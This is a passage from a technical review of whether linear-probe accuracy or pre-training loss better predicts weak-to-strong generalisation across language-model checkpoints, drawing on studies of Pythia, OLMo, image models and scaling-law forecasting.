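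Another possible explanation for the plateau is that the activations of later checkpoints stopped becoming more useful for these two tasks, at least to a linear classifier. Yao and colleagues suggest that errors in the weak labels trapped the later students. But their probes, which learned from the datasets' own labels, levelled off in much the same way, and errors in the weak labels cannot explain that. A plot of the strong ceiling at each checkpoint would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published curves show only the student's accuracy and the supervisor's level.

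The resemblance between the probe's curve and the student's curve is what led the team to compute correlations.

### The results for probe accuracy and loss

The curves cover all of pre-training, but the correlations use only the first 50 checkpoints of each model. Yao and colleagues give no reason for stopping there. For Pythia, the 50th checkpoint is at step 39,000, 27% of the way through training. This range covers all of the early failure but leaves out the last 104 checkpoints.

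The part of training covered by the first 50 OLMo checkpoints is less clear. Yao and colleagues say they took the first 100 checkpoints and then every fifth one up to the 962nd, which would make about 272 checkpoints, not 317. According to the *Model Card for OLMo 7B*, the Allen Institute released a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a run of just over 556,000 steps, so that release has no 962nd checkpoint. Yao and colleagues may have used a different release. If they used this one, the first 50 checkpoints end at about step 50,000, 9% of the way through training. By then the model had seen about 220 billion tokens, compared with 82 billion for Pythia at its 50th checkpoint.

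The table below combines the two sets of results. Each row shows how probe accuracy and loss correlate with weak-to-strong accuracy for one model and dataset. The Spearman values for loss are negative because lower loss goes with higher accuracy, so only their size matters for the comparison.

| Model and dataset | Probe R² | Loss R² | Probe ρ | Loss ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
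| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.49 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |

All eight correlations are in the expected direction. The p-values for the probe are all below 0.000001, and the largest for the loss is about 0.0004. If we treat the checkpoints as independent, probe accuracy and loss are both clearly related to weak-to-strong accuracy over this part of training.

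Probe accuracy has a higher R² than pre-training loss in three of the four rows. The exception is OLMo on HH-RLHF, where the loss is ahead by less than 0.01. Probe accuracy also does better on Spearman's ρ in three rows, but there the exception is OLMo on CAI-Harmless.

R² is easier to interpret when converted to a prediction error. Suppose that weak-to-strong accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across the 50 checkpoints. In the probe's best result, where R² is 0.90, a straight-line fit would typically miss by 1.6 points. A fit to the loss on the same model and dataset would typically miss by 4.3 points, hardly better than always predicting the average. On OLMo and HH-RLHF, a fit to either predictor would typically miss by 3.7 points, too large an error to be much help in choosing between two checkpoints whose accuracies differed by a point or two.

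The probe's R² exceeds that of the loss by an average of 0.47 on Pythia but only 0.10 on OLMo. The timing of the checkpoints may explain part of this difference. Pythia has eleven very early checkpoints, while OLMo has no such cluster. At those checkpoints, students fail whatever the loss is, so a linear function of the loss fits their results badly.

The probe's advantage also depends on the measure. The average size of Pearson's r (the square root of R²) is 0.79 for the probe and 0.59 for the loss, a difference of 0.20. The average size of ρ is 0.60 for the probe and 0.52 for the loss, a difference of 0.08. So a straight line fits the accuracies considerably better when it is based on the probe than on the loss, but the probe is only slightly better for putting the checkpoints in order.

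The probe's r is well above its ρ in the two CAI-Harmless rows, at 0.95 versus 0.76 for Pythia and 0.75 versus 0.39 for OLMo. One would expect this pattern if the probe tracked the large change from failing to successful students but often misordered checkpoints with similar accuracies. Tracking the large change may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a checkpoint can learn from weak labels at all, but choosing the best of several good checkpoints requires the finer ordering.

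The row for Pythia on HH-RLHF may compare the probe and the loss over different numbers of checkpoints. The probe's p-values and the other three for the loss match a test over 50 checkpoints, but the loss's p-value in this row matches a test over about 30. Either that p-value is wrong or the team measured the loss on fewer checkpoints.

### What Yao and colleagues conclude

Yao and colleagues call the probe a "substantially more predictive indicator" of weak-to-strong performance than standard evaluation loss. They included the loss to account for possible confounds, since a probe that predicted no better might have reflected only general improvement in the model. They take the probe's higher R² to suggest that weak-to-strong performance depends on how far pre-training has made the particular concept linearly decodable.

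In the main text, they write that the emergence of weak-to-strong generalisation is "closely associated" with linear decodability, which is a fair description of a correlation. But elsewhere they call the linear structure a necessary foundation for learning from weak supervision and a practical prerequisite for surpassing the supervisor. The correlations cannot establish either claim, because many things about a model change together early in pre-training. A direct test would alter how decodable the concept is in one checkpoint, change the rest of the model as little as possible, and measure whether the student still outperformed its supervisor.

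The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models encode high-level concepts as directions in their activations. If this is right, Yao and colleagues suggest, measurements such as probe accuracy could let researchers estimate whether weak-to-strong generalisation is feasible before they do extensive fine-tuning. A team with 154 checkpoints could quickly probe them all and fine-tune only the promising ones.

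To do that, the team would need to know what probe accuracy counts as promising. Yao and colleagues say that students can surpass their supervisors once the concept is "sufficiently linearly separable", but they give no threshold, and a threshold from one dataset might not carry over to another. The team would also need true labels to fit the probe. The experiment tests only whether measurements from a checkpoint predict how that same checkpoint will generalise.

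One limit they acknowledge is the narrow range of tasks. Their experiments on language models focus on reward modelling for harmlessness and helpfulness, and they propose extending the work to mathematical reasoning, code generation and other frontier models. The narrow range could affect the result in either direction. A probe or a loss would have more variation to predict on tasks such as language classification, where Burns and colleagues saw students recover much more of the gap.

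Reward modelling also suits a linear probe unusually well, because each reply already has a label. Writing a proof or a program takes a long sequence of correct steps, and the label a probe should predict is less obvious. A researcher could train the probe to recognise correct solutions, but a model might recognise a correct solution well before it could write one.

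## Why linear decodability might predict generalisation

Probe accuracy and weak-to-strong accuracy rose together across the early Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, but many things about a model improve early in training. The case for the probe is stronger because there is some evidence that a mechanism connects the two accuracies, and some that they still correlate when training progress cannot be the cause.

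Linear decodability might predict generalisation because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples usually changes a large model's weights only slightly, so the fine-tuned model mostly reuses the representations it learned in pre-training. If a linear probe can already separate harmless replies from harmful ones, fine-tuning only has to find the same direction in the model's activations, and even labels with many mistakes can be enough for that. Otherwise, the model has to learn the concept from the labels, including the wrong ones.

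### Pre-training as a head start

Yao and colleagues put a version of this idea into mathematics. In their model, each input x is a list of d random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Its variance is 1 in every direction except along a unit vector v, where it is larger by λ:

x ~ N(0, I + λvvᵀ)

The vector v stands for the main concept that pre-training extracts from its data. The label to be learned depends on another unit vector, v*:

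y = f(v*·x)

The function f is a fixed curve. The supervisor and the student both apply f, each with its own unit vector in d-dimensional space, so a model is defined by the direction of its vector. The closer that direction is to v*, the more accurate the model. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The supervisor's vector has a positive dot product with v*, so its labels are informative but systematically wrong.

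The alignment ρ = |v·v*| measures how relevant the pre-training concept is to the task. It ranges from 0, when the concept is unrelated to the task, to 1, when the concept is exactly the right one.

Without pre-training, the student starts from a random arrow. In many dimensions, a random arrow is almost at right angles to v*, with a dot product of about 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the width of a typical model with 7 billion parameters, that is 1/64.

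The choice of f makes this a bad place to start. To represent concepts that are hard to learn from scratch, Yao and colleagues assume that f has no overall linear or quadratic trend. One example is f(z) = z³ − 3z. With this f, and data that have no dominant direction, the average loss is 6 − 6m³, where m is the dot product of the student's arrow with v*. The loss therefore falls with slope 18m² as m increases, which is about a thousand times steeper at m = 1/2 than at m = 1/64. The student computes each step from one random example, and when m is small, the noise in those steps swamps the slope.

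Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, a randomly initialised student ends up no closer to v* than it began, even when it trains on true labels. The strong ceiling therefore fails too, and the weak supervisor outperforms both students.

They model pre-training as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If the extra variance λ is large enough for the sample size, PCA finds a direction close to v, and the student starts there. If that direction has a dot product of 0.9 with v, and ρ is 0.8, the student's initial dot product with v* is about 0.72, an angle of 44 degrees. Unlike the random start, this one does not get worse as d grows.

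A good start helps because the loss has a convenient shape near v*. Yao and colleagues define a region around v* that contains every arrow w with w·v* ≥ τ, and prove that inside it

⟨∇L(w), w − v*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v*‖² − φ‖w − v*‖

where L is the average loss on the weak labels. The left side measures how strongly an average training step moves the student towards v*. On the right, μ describes how sharply the true loss curves around v*, and φ is the most that the supervisor's mistakes can distort the gradient. The right side is positive whenever the student is further than φ/μ from v*. At that distance the weak labels still pull it towards the truth, despite their mistakes. Closer in, the mistakes can be as strong as the pull, and the guarantee runs out.

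The main theorem follows the student through T training steps. Its expected squared distance from v* is at most

s(2 − 2τ) + (1 − s)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²), where s = (1 − δμ/d)^T

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. Here δ sets the size of the steps and G limits the noise in them. The bound is a weighted average. At the start s is 1, and the bound is the squared distance from v* to the edge of the region. As training continues, s shrinks and the weight moves to the second bracket, which is a floor. If τ is 0.7, the first part is 0.6. If the floor is 0.2, the bound falls to 0.4 by the time s reaches one half, and then approaches 0.2.

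Smaller steps reduce the floor's noise term, 7δG/μ, but extra training cannot remove the other term, 2φ²/μ², which comes from the supervisor's bias.

The role of ρ provides the strongest support here for using probes. In one of the simulations, students with ρ = 0.1 failed no matter how strong the dominant direction was. Pre-training had captured the structure of the data very well, but that structure was wrong for the task. Pre-training loss measures how well a model has captured its data overall, so if success depends on one particular concept, a measurement of that concept ought to predict it better.

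### What the theory leaves out

The theory includes neither probes nor loss, so it does not compare them directly. It concerns PCA on random numbers, without text, layers or next-token prediction, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss much of how large networks learn features.

The link to probing is also loose. Yao and colleagues treat x as a stand-in for a pre-trained model's activations, but they also assume that f has no linear trend. For Gaussian data, this means that the best linear prediction of y from x is a constant, so a linear regression fitted to these "activations" would learn nothing about y, whatever the value of ρ. The alignment describes where the student starts. The theorem does not show that a pre-trained model with a good starting point for a concept also has activations from which a probe can decode it, though that is a natural extra assumption.

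The guarantees are numerically very weak. In three worked examples, the region where the theorem applies extends between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from v*, and the permitted step size is tiny. With the constants from the most favourable example, s takes about 58,000 training examples per dimension to fall to one half, whereas the language-model students had about one example per dimension. Yao and colleagues describe the radii as worst-case figures and say the purpose is to prove that a region of fixed size exists.

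Their simulations suggest that much rougher starts, at angles of around 50 degrees, can also work. But in one of them, the supervisor's dot product with v* is 0.5 and the successful students start at 0.7 and 0.9, so they were already closer to v* than their supervisor before training on any weak labels. A better test is a student that started at 0.4, behind the supervisor, and finished ahead when the learning rate was in the right range. The simulated task is also easier than the theory requires. The curve z³ − 3z has no linear trend only if v*·x has a variance of 1, and in the main simulations the dominant direction raises that variance to as much as 16.

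Pre-training is not always necessary for a student to surpass its supervisor, either. Yao and colleagues list four theoretical papers in which a randomly initialised student does so because of greater capacity, regularisation or early stopping. They reply that these papers show the effect is statistically possible, but that pre-training makes it reliable in language models. That may be right, but only experiments on real models can settle it.

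### New labels for old facts

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested whether a probe could predict which kinds of fact would support new learning. They compared different kinds of fact within one finished model, so training progress cannot explain the result.

They began with relations such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new name. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra", for example. They fine-tuned the model on the new names for some of the places without telling it the rule, then tested it on the rest, to see whether a model that had learned to match Paris with "crab" would also choose "crab" for Munich.

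The prompts present the animals as emblems in an invented novel, so the model is not learning falsehoods about geography. Because the pairing is random, the model can't have learned it in pre-training. To answer correctly for Munich, it has to use something Munich and Paris have in common, and the obvious candidate is what it has already learned about continents.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze fitted a linear probe for each relation. They gave the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in", recorded the activation at the last token of "Paris", and used PCA to compress it to 16 numbers. The probe had to predict the original answer, Europe, from those numbers. They scored each place with a probe that had not been trained on it, and chose the layer using a separate split of the data. They averaged accuracy over the answers so that common ones would not dominate, and subtracted the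 score for always guessing the most common answer.

They also measured recall, which is how often the pre-trained model itself ranks the correct original answer above the other candidates. A model might do well on the new labels simply because it has learned the old facts. If so, recall should predict generalisation as well as the probe does.

The study covers 70 relations and 11 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its fine-tuning examples perfectly, so differences on the held-out examples don't come from incomplete training. For each model, Mehri and Schütze computed correlations across the 70 relations. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the 11 models.

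| Predictor of accuracy on held-out examples | Pearson's r |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, no controls | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear probe, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear probe, controlling for recall, number of answers, number of fine-tuning subjects and how often the subjects occur in text | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall, no controls | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for the linear probe | 0.40 to 0.58 |

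An r of 0.90 means that a linear fit to the probe's score accounts for 81% of the variation in generalisation between relations. Recall alone accounts for between 40% and 55%, so a model can evidently state a set of facts reliably and still be unable to generalise from them. The probe also accounts for between half and two thirds of the variation that all four controls together leave unexplained.

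The result does not depend much on the random choices in the design. On the smallest model, r stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts and events, replaced the animals. Three repetitions with new pairings and training seeds gave r values of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92.

The fine-tuned models' mistakes also suggest a link between linear decodability and generalisation. A model that outputs "zebra" for Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 wrong answers back in this way and checked whether they matched the probe's three highest-ranked answers or the pre-trained model's top three. They split the credit for an error when several explanations fitted it. The probe's answers received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled among the subjects. The pre-trained model's answers received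 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most errors match neither, but the probe carries information about individual subjects as well as whole relations.

One reason for the high correlations is that the probe and the fine-tuned model perform nearly the same task. Both learn from the same places and have to sort new places into the same groups. Only the names of the groups differ, and those names are arbitrary to a linear classifier. The probe is like a small version of the fine-tuning run that takes less compute. That makes it a good predictor for practical purposes, but it leaves open whether linearity itself matters. A nearest-neighbour classifier or a small neural network fitted to the same activations might have predicted generalisation just as well, and Mehri and Schütze do not report correlations for either.

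The experiment also provides no direct evidence about checkpoints, because it used 11 released models and no intermediate checkpoints, and its correlations rank relations within a model. Pre-training loss cannot rank those relations, since it is the same for all 70. (A loss measured separately on each relation's answers would vary, and recall is the closest measure to that in this experiment.) The finding shows that the probe provides information about particular concepts that a single loss does not, but it leaves open whether the probe would be better at ranking 50 checkpoints on one concept, which is what the Pythia and OLMo correlations concern.

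Finally, the fine-tuning labels were all correct under the new naming scheme, whereas a student model in a weak-to-strong experiment is also trained on its supervisor's mistakes.

### Which of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) explains how activations can determine which mistakes the student copies. Its theory treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to fixed activations, so it describes a student with a linear head especially well.

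A small example from their paper shows the idea. The true label y is a random number with variance 1. The supervisor's activations contain only a blurred version of it,

√0.6 · y + √0.4 · ζ

where ζ is unrelated noise, also with variance 1. The best prediction the supervisor can make from this is about 0.6y + 0.49ζ, which has a mean squared error of 0.40. The student's activations contain y itself but no trace of ζ. When the student learns from the supervisor's labels, it finds that they go up by 0.6 whenever y goes up by 1, and it has no way to reproduce the ζ part on new examples. It therefore predicts 0.6y, with a mean squared error of only 0.16.

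The student copies the supervisor's tendency to predict values too close to zero because its own activations can represent that mistake. Its activations can't represent the supervisor's other mistake, so it doesn't copy that one. This holds even if the student memorises the weak labels. In the example, its activations also contain a great many small noise directions, which let it fit the training labels almost exactly, including ζ, but have almost no effect on new examples.

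For the general case, Xue and colleagues use two matrices computed from the main directions of each model's activations. P_w keeps the part of any set of labels that the weak model can express, and P_s does the same for the strong model. If ŷ lists the true labels of n examples, the average squared gap between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling is approximately

‖P_s(I − P_w)ŷ‖² / n

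I − P_w leaves the part of the labels that the supervisor misses, and P_s then keeps the portion of that part the student could have learned. The smaller the result, the less the student loses by training on weak labels.

The formula requires true labels, but an upper limit on it can be calculated from the two models' activations alone. This limit is the operator norm of P_s(I − P_w), the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any set of labels. Xue and colleagues tested in three settings whether this norm predicts the student's error.

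| Strong student | Weak supervisors | Tasks | What fine-tuning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | Linear head |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Linear head |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model |

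They report strong rank correlations in all three. In the Qwen experiment, the measure also predicted the student's error among the smaller supervisors, where the size of the supervisor's activations predicted it poorly. In the molecular experiment, the supervisors came in three sizes and were pre-trained for between 1 and 50 epochs. Some small supervisors produced better students than larger ones did, probably because they had trained for longer, and the measure reflected this.

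These results support the general claim behind probing, that the linear structure of activations shapes what a student learns from flawed labels. They are less direct evidence for probe accuracy itself. Each experiment fixes the student and varies the supervisor, whereas Yao and colleagues fixed the supervisor and varied the student. A measure that identifies the best teacher for Qwen-7B might not identify the best Pythia checkpoint to teach. The operator norm also does not depend on the labels, so it has the same value for harmlessness and helpfulness if the texts are the same, whereas a linear probe can distinguish the two concepts.

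The label-free measure has four adjustable settings. In the Qwen experiment, Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations on each dataset and reported the best, which they could identify only by using true labels. The worst combinations still gave correlations of around 0.6, so the result does not depend entirely on the tuning.

In the Qwen experiment, where fine-tuning changed the whole model, last-layer activations gave worse predictions than activations from throughout the model. Yao and colleagues used only last-layer probes for their correlations. If their students were fully fine-tuned, they may have understated how well probing can predict generalisation.

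### An earlier test on image models

Computer-vision researchers faced the problem of choosing a checkpoint some years before weak-to-strong generalisation became a topic. Li, Jia and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem in *Ranking Neural Checkpoints* (2020). They fine-tuned each checkpoint on four image-classification tasks, searched over training settings to get the best result, and tested which low-compute measurements would have predicted the resulting ranking.

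One group of 12 checkpoints resembles our case. Four were saved at different stages of each of three pre-training runs, which used different image collections. The last checkpoint was not always the best. On a task with medical images, for example, a network saved after 270,000 steps on ImageNet did better than the same network after 300,000, so ranking them purely by training progress would have put them in the wrong order.

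Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each checkpoint and concluded that linear separability was a strong indicator of performance after full fine-tuning. For checkpoints pre-trained as classifiers, the probe was among the second-best methods. The best method overall was a new measure of how well clusters of features predict the labels. Fine-tuning each checkpoint briefly and comparing the early results predicted the final ranking poorly.

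Probes also have a practical advantage on this benchmark, because probe accuracy is on the same scale for every network. Some of the networks were pre-trained to classify images, others to solve visual puzzles and others to tell real images from generated ones. Their pre-training losses measure different things, so ranking the networks by loss would not be meaningful. Probes lose this advantage within one language model's training run, where every checkpoint has the same objective and vocabulary and the losses can be compared directly.

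### The masked autoencoder counterexample

The best-known evidence against probe accuracy as a predictor also comes from computer vision. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to pre-train image models by hiding 75% of each picture and training the network to reconstruct it. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a smaller decoder, discarded after pre-training, fills in the rest. The paper compares this method with MoCo v3, which trains a network to give similar activations to different views of the same picture.

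The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, for encoders of the same size.

| Pre-training method | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, decoder with 1 block | 65.5 | 84.8 |
| Masked autoencoder, decoder with 8 blocks | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 77.6 | 84.1 |

MoCo v3 is 4.1 points ahead of the better masked autoencoder on the linear probe but 0.8 points behind after fine-tuning, so choosing by probe accuracy would select the wrong model. Between the two masked autoencoders, a deeper decoder raises probe accuracy by 8 points but fine-tuned accuracy by only a tenth of a point. He and colleagues concluded that the two measurements were largely uncorrelated, and that linear probing misses features that are strong but non-linear. When they fine-tuned just the last block of the encoder, its accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%, so much of the useful information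 was already there but took a non-linear step to extract.

This refutes any general rule that higher probe accuracy means better generalisation. It is less clear how much this evidence weakens the narrower claim about language-model checkpoints, and defenders of the probe have several replies.

The most obvious difference is that the table compares different ways of pre-training, while a series of checkpoints comes from a single run. A network trained to reconstruct pixels and one trained to match views could easily differ in how linearly they store their knowledge. Successive checkpoints have the same objective and architecture, so a rise in probe accuracy is more likely to mean that the model has learned something, although the way it stores a concept could also change during training.

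The outcomes also differ in range. All three fine-tuned accuracies lie within 0.8 points of each other, which leaves little for any measurement to predict, whereas the gap between failing and successful students on the early Pythia checkpoints is large enough for a crude measurement to detect. Anyone who makes this reply concedes a good deal, though, because it means the probe may be unable to distinguish between good checkpoints.

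The amount of fine-tuning data is another difference. ImageNet has about 1.28 million labelled training images, enough for a network to reorganise its features. The weak-to-strong students were trained for one pass on 4,000 labels, which leaves much less opportunity to make a non-linear feature linear, and none if only the linear head was trained. On this view, the probe should become a worse predictor as fine-tuning gets heavier. Mehri and Schütze's results fit this only in part. They updated every weight for 20 epochs and still found correlations of about 0.9, but their datasets were small and their learning rate was low.

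The last reply is that a probe on an earlier layer might have been a fairer test. He and colleagues suggest that the final layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, and that a deeper decoder takes over some of this, leaving the encoder's output more abstract. That would explain why decoder depth affects probe accuracy so much and fine-tuning accuracy so little. Language models could have the same problem, since their final layers have to prepare a prediction of the next token. Yao and colleagues could check this by computing the same correlations for the other 31 layers they probed.

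## The case for pre-training loss

Measuring a model's loss doesn't require choosing a layer, as probing does, because loss is computed from the model's final output. Loss fitted weak-to-strong accuracy less closely than the probe did in most of the Pythia and OLMo results, but the wider evidence for loss as a predictor comes from far more models and tasks. Nearly all of that evidence concerns prompted performance, in which researchers give a pre-trained model a question, perhaps after a few worked examples, and score its answer without fine-tuning.

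### Equal loss, equal performance

Researchers used to describe new abilities in terms of model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. But a small model trained on more text can outperform a much larger one. For example, LLaMA-13B could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

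In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used pre-training loss instead of model size to predict performance. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text and the same tokeniser. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 datasets, ranging from trivia questions to mathematical word problems.

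When the team plotted score against loss, the checkpoints of all three models fell on a single curve for each dataset. At a loss of about 2.0, two of the models had indistinguishable scores on trivia questions, although one was at least four times the size of the other. The team then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models' results also largely fell on shared curves. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they reached it by being large or by training for longer.

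The pattern also held for Pythia and for most of the LLaMA results, which Du and colleagues read off published graphs. The exception was the largest LLaMA model, which during the first 10% of its training did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the graphs caused this, but could not test this without the checkpoints.

The table gives the correlations between score and loss for eight of the datasets. R² here is the square of the published Pearson's r.

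| Dataset | Task | Spearman's ρ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | −0.996 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | −0.996 | 0.99 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.978 | 0.98 |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | −0.977 | 0.93 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | −0.804 | 0.82 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | −0.831 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | −0.975 | 0.76 |
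| GSM8K-Chinese | The same problems in Chinese | −0.948 | 0.69 |

Even the lowest R² is well above the 0.26 to 0.45 that Yao and colleagues found for loss on Pythia and OLMo. Much of the difference probably comes from the checkpoints covering different parts of training. The 50 Pythia checkpoints stop at 82 billion tokens, and Du and colleagues had saved only about one checkpoint of each model by then. Their series therefore skips the early part of training, where a straight line fits worst.

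Du and colleagues also studied a different outcome, performance under prompting. They cite earlier work in which models with the same loss performed differently after fine-tuning because their architectures differed. That problem would not arise among checkpoints from one training run, which share an architecture. But high correlations with prompted scores are only indirect evidence that loss predicts what a model learns from 4,000 labels, some of them wrong.

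### A threshold in the loss

On the last four datasets in the table, all three large models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of 9, and then gradually improved. The threshold was about the same for all four, although two consist of exam questions and two of word problems, in two languages. None of the 28 smaller models did much better than chance on any of these datasets.

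This led Du and colleagues to redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. If 0 stands for chance performance, the score as a function of loss L is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. The older definition follows as a special case. When models of different sizes train on the same number of tokens, larger ones reach a lower loss, so a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size.

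Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for getting closer to the right answer. To test this, Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exam questions with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss passed the threshold. The Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities (lower is better), improved earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. If it always gives option A a probability of 1, it scores 1.5 on average, and if it spreads its probability evenly over four options, it scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 suggests that the model has learned something about the questions, and the models scored below 0.75 only after their loss passed the threshold.

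A threshold of this kind could also describe the Pythia and OLMo students, the earliest of which failed regardless of their loss. The low R² for loss is therefore weaker evidence against loss as a predictor than it seems.

The threshold is much less useful as a warning. Du and colleagues found it by training models past it, and they stress that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from models with higher loss. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their text and tokeniser. A developer with a different corpus would have to find the threshold again by training a model past it, and that model would already have the ability.

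### Forecasting in two steps

Developers want to know how a large model will score before they pay to train it. Benchmark accuracy is hard to extrapolate from small models, because many of these still score at chance. Loss falls smoothly from the start, so a common method is to predict the large model's loss from its training compute, then convert that loss into accuracy.

Suppose a developer trains three small models and measures their loss on the correct answers to a four-option benchmark. Compute C is in FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations used in training. The losses fit the curve

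L(C) = 0.5 + (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.15)

The second step uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts at chance and levels off near the top:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.70 / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.9)))

These invented formulas give the following values.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.50 | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 1.21 | 28% |
| 10²² | 1.00 | 44% |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 0.75 | 82% |

For the large model, C / 10²⁰ is 10,000, and 10,000^(−0.15) is 0.25, so the predicted loss is 0.75. The exponent in the sigmoid is then 10 × (0.75 − 0.9) = −1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is 0.22, the predicted accuracy is 0.25 + 0.70/1.22, or 82%.

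Small errors in the first step can matter a great deal. If the large model's loss turned out to be 0.80, its accuracy would be 76%, six points below the forecast. The second step is also unreliable here because no small model scored above 44%, which leaves little data for fitting the upper half of the sigmoid. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's report on its 2024 models, addresses this problem by fitting the second curve to both small models, trained with up to 10²² FLOPs, and older models that had used more compute. Its forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude and only slightly underestimated the flagship model's performance.

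Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, used loss on general text for both steps. They trained 12 models with between 43 million and 3 billion parameters and fitted the first curve to the finished models. For the second step they also used intermediate checkpoints, saved at every thirtieth of each run, which gave them many more data points for little extra compute. They kept only checkpoints that scored at least five points above chance. A straight line worked better than a sigmoid, with an average R² of 0.93 across benchmarks. Dropping the checkpoints near chance removes the flat part of the curve, which is probably why a straight line was enough.

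Their forecasts for six benchmarks were within 5% of the actual score for a model with 7 billion parameters and within 10% for one with 13 billion. These are relative errors, so a 5% error on a score of 60 is three points. The two large models used about five and ten times as much compute as the largest of the small models, so the extrapolation was much shorter than Meta's.

### General loss and task loss

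The worked example and Chen and colleagues' method use different kinds of loss. General loss is the ordinary pre-training loss on a large sample of text. Task loss covers only correct answers. If q is a question and a is its correct answer, the loss on that answer is

ℓ = −ln p(a | q)

and task loss is the average over the benchmark, often adjusted for the length of the answers.

General loss cannot show which ability a model is about to gain, because it averages over too many other things. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the model's task loss on those tokens falls from 4 to 0.5 as it learns to add. General loss falls by only 0.00035, which nobody would notice. If the model made no progress on history, its task loss on history would stay the same, so a developer could tell which of the two subjects it had improved at.

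Changing the mixture of training data causes a similar problem. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing some code with general text can lower a model's loss on general text and raise its loss on code, so the average stays the same even though the model's abilities have changed. When they varied the share of code between 0 and 50%, forecasts from the average loss were poor. Measuring loss separately on five kinds of text, including mathematics and code, brought most errors within 10%, but errors on trivia questions were still 20 to 30%. They also used the method to predict the best mixture for a one-billion-parameter model on a set of science questions. The prediction was 22% code, and a model trained on that mixture outperformed those trained on the mixtures they had already tried.

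When all the models trained on the same mixture, though, the separate losses moved together and gave worse forecasts than the average loss. Successive checkpoints are closer to this case because they usually share a data mixture, so splitting general loss by type of text might add little within one training run. A developer who wants to follow a particular ability would then need a loss on that ability itself.

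Task loss requires correct answers, so it lacks the main advantage general loss has over a probe. It can also fall without any gain in accuracy. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 0.01 to 0.02 and that of a wrong option from 0.02 to 0.04, the loss on the right answer falls from 4.6 to 3.9, but the model still chooses the wrong one. Du and colleagues note that, in earlier work, the loss on wrong options fell alongside the loss on right ones for most of training, and the two separated only near the end. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) argues that the loss on answers can be nearly as hard to forecast as accuracy, because it too can change abruptly and tasks vary widely in difficulty.

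Yao and colleagues compared the probe only with a general loss. For harmlessness, a closer comparison would be a loss that uses the same labels as the probe, such as one based on how much more probability the model gives to the chosen reply than to the rejected one. It would need no classifier or choice of layer, and would have a separate value for each concept. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the probe's advantage comes from reading activations and how much from using information about the task.

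### Why developers rely on loss

General loss can be measured without labels or choosing a regularisation strength, and the same held-out text works for every checkpoint. The measurement is also precise. If per-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 and are roughly independent, their average over a million tokens has a standard error of 0.003. Probe accuracy is much noisier because labelled test sets are far smaller.

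Its biggest advantage is that developers can estimate it for models that don't exist yet. A widely used formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

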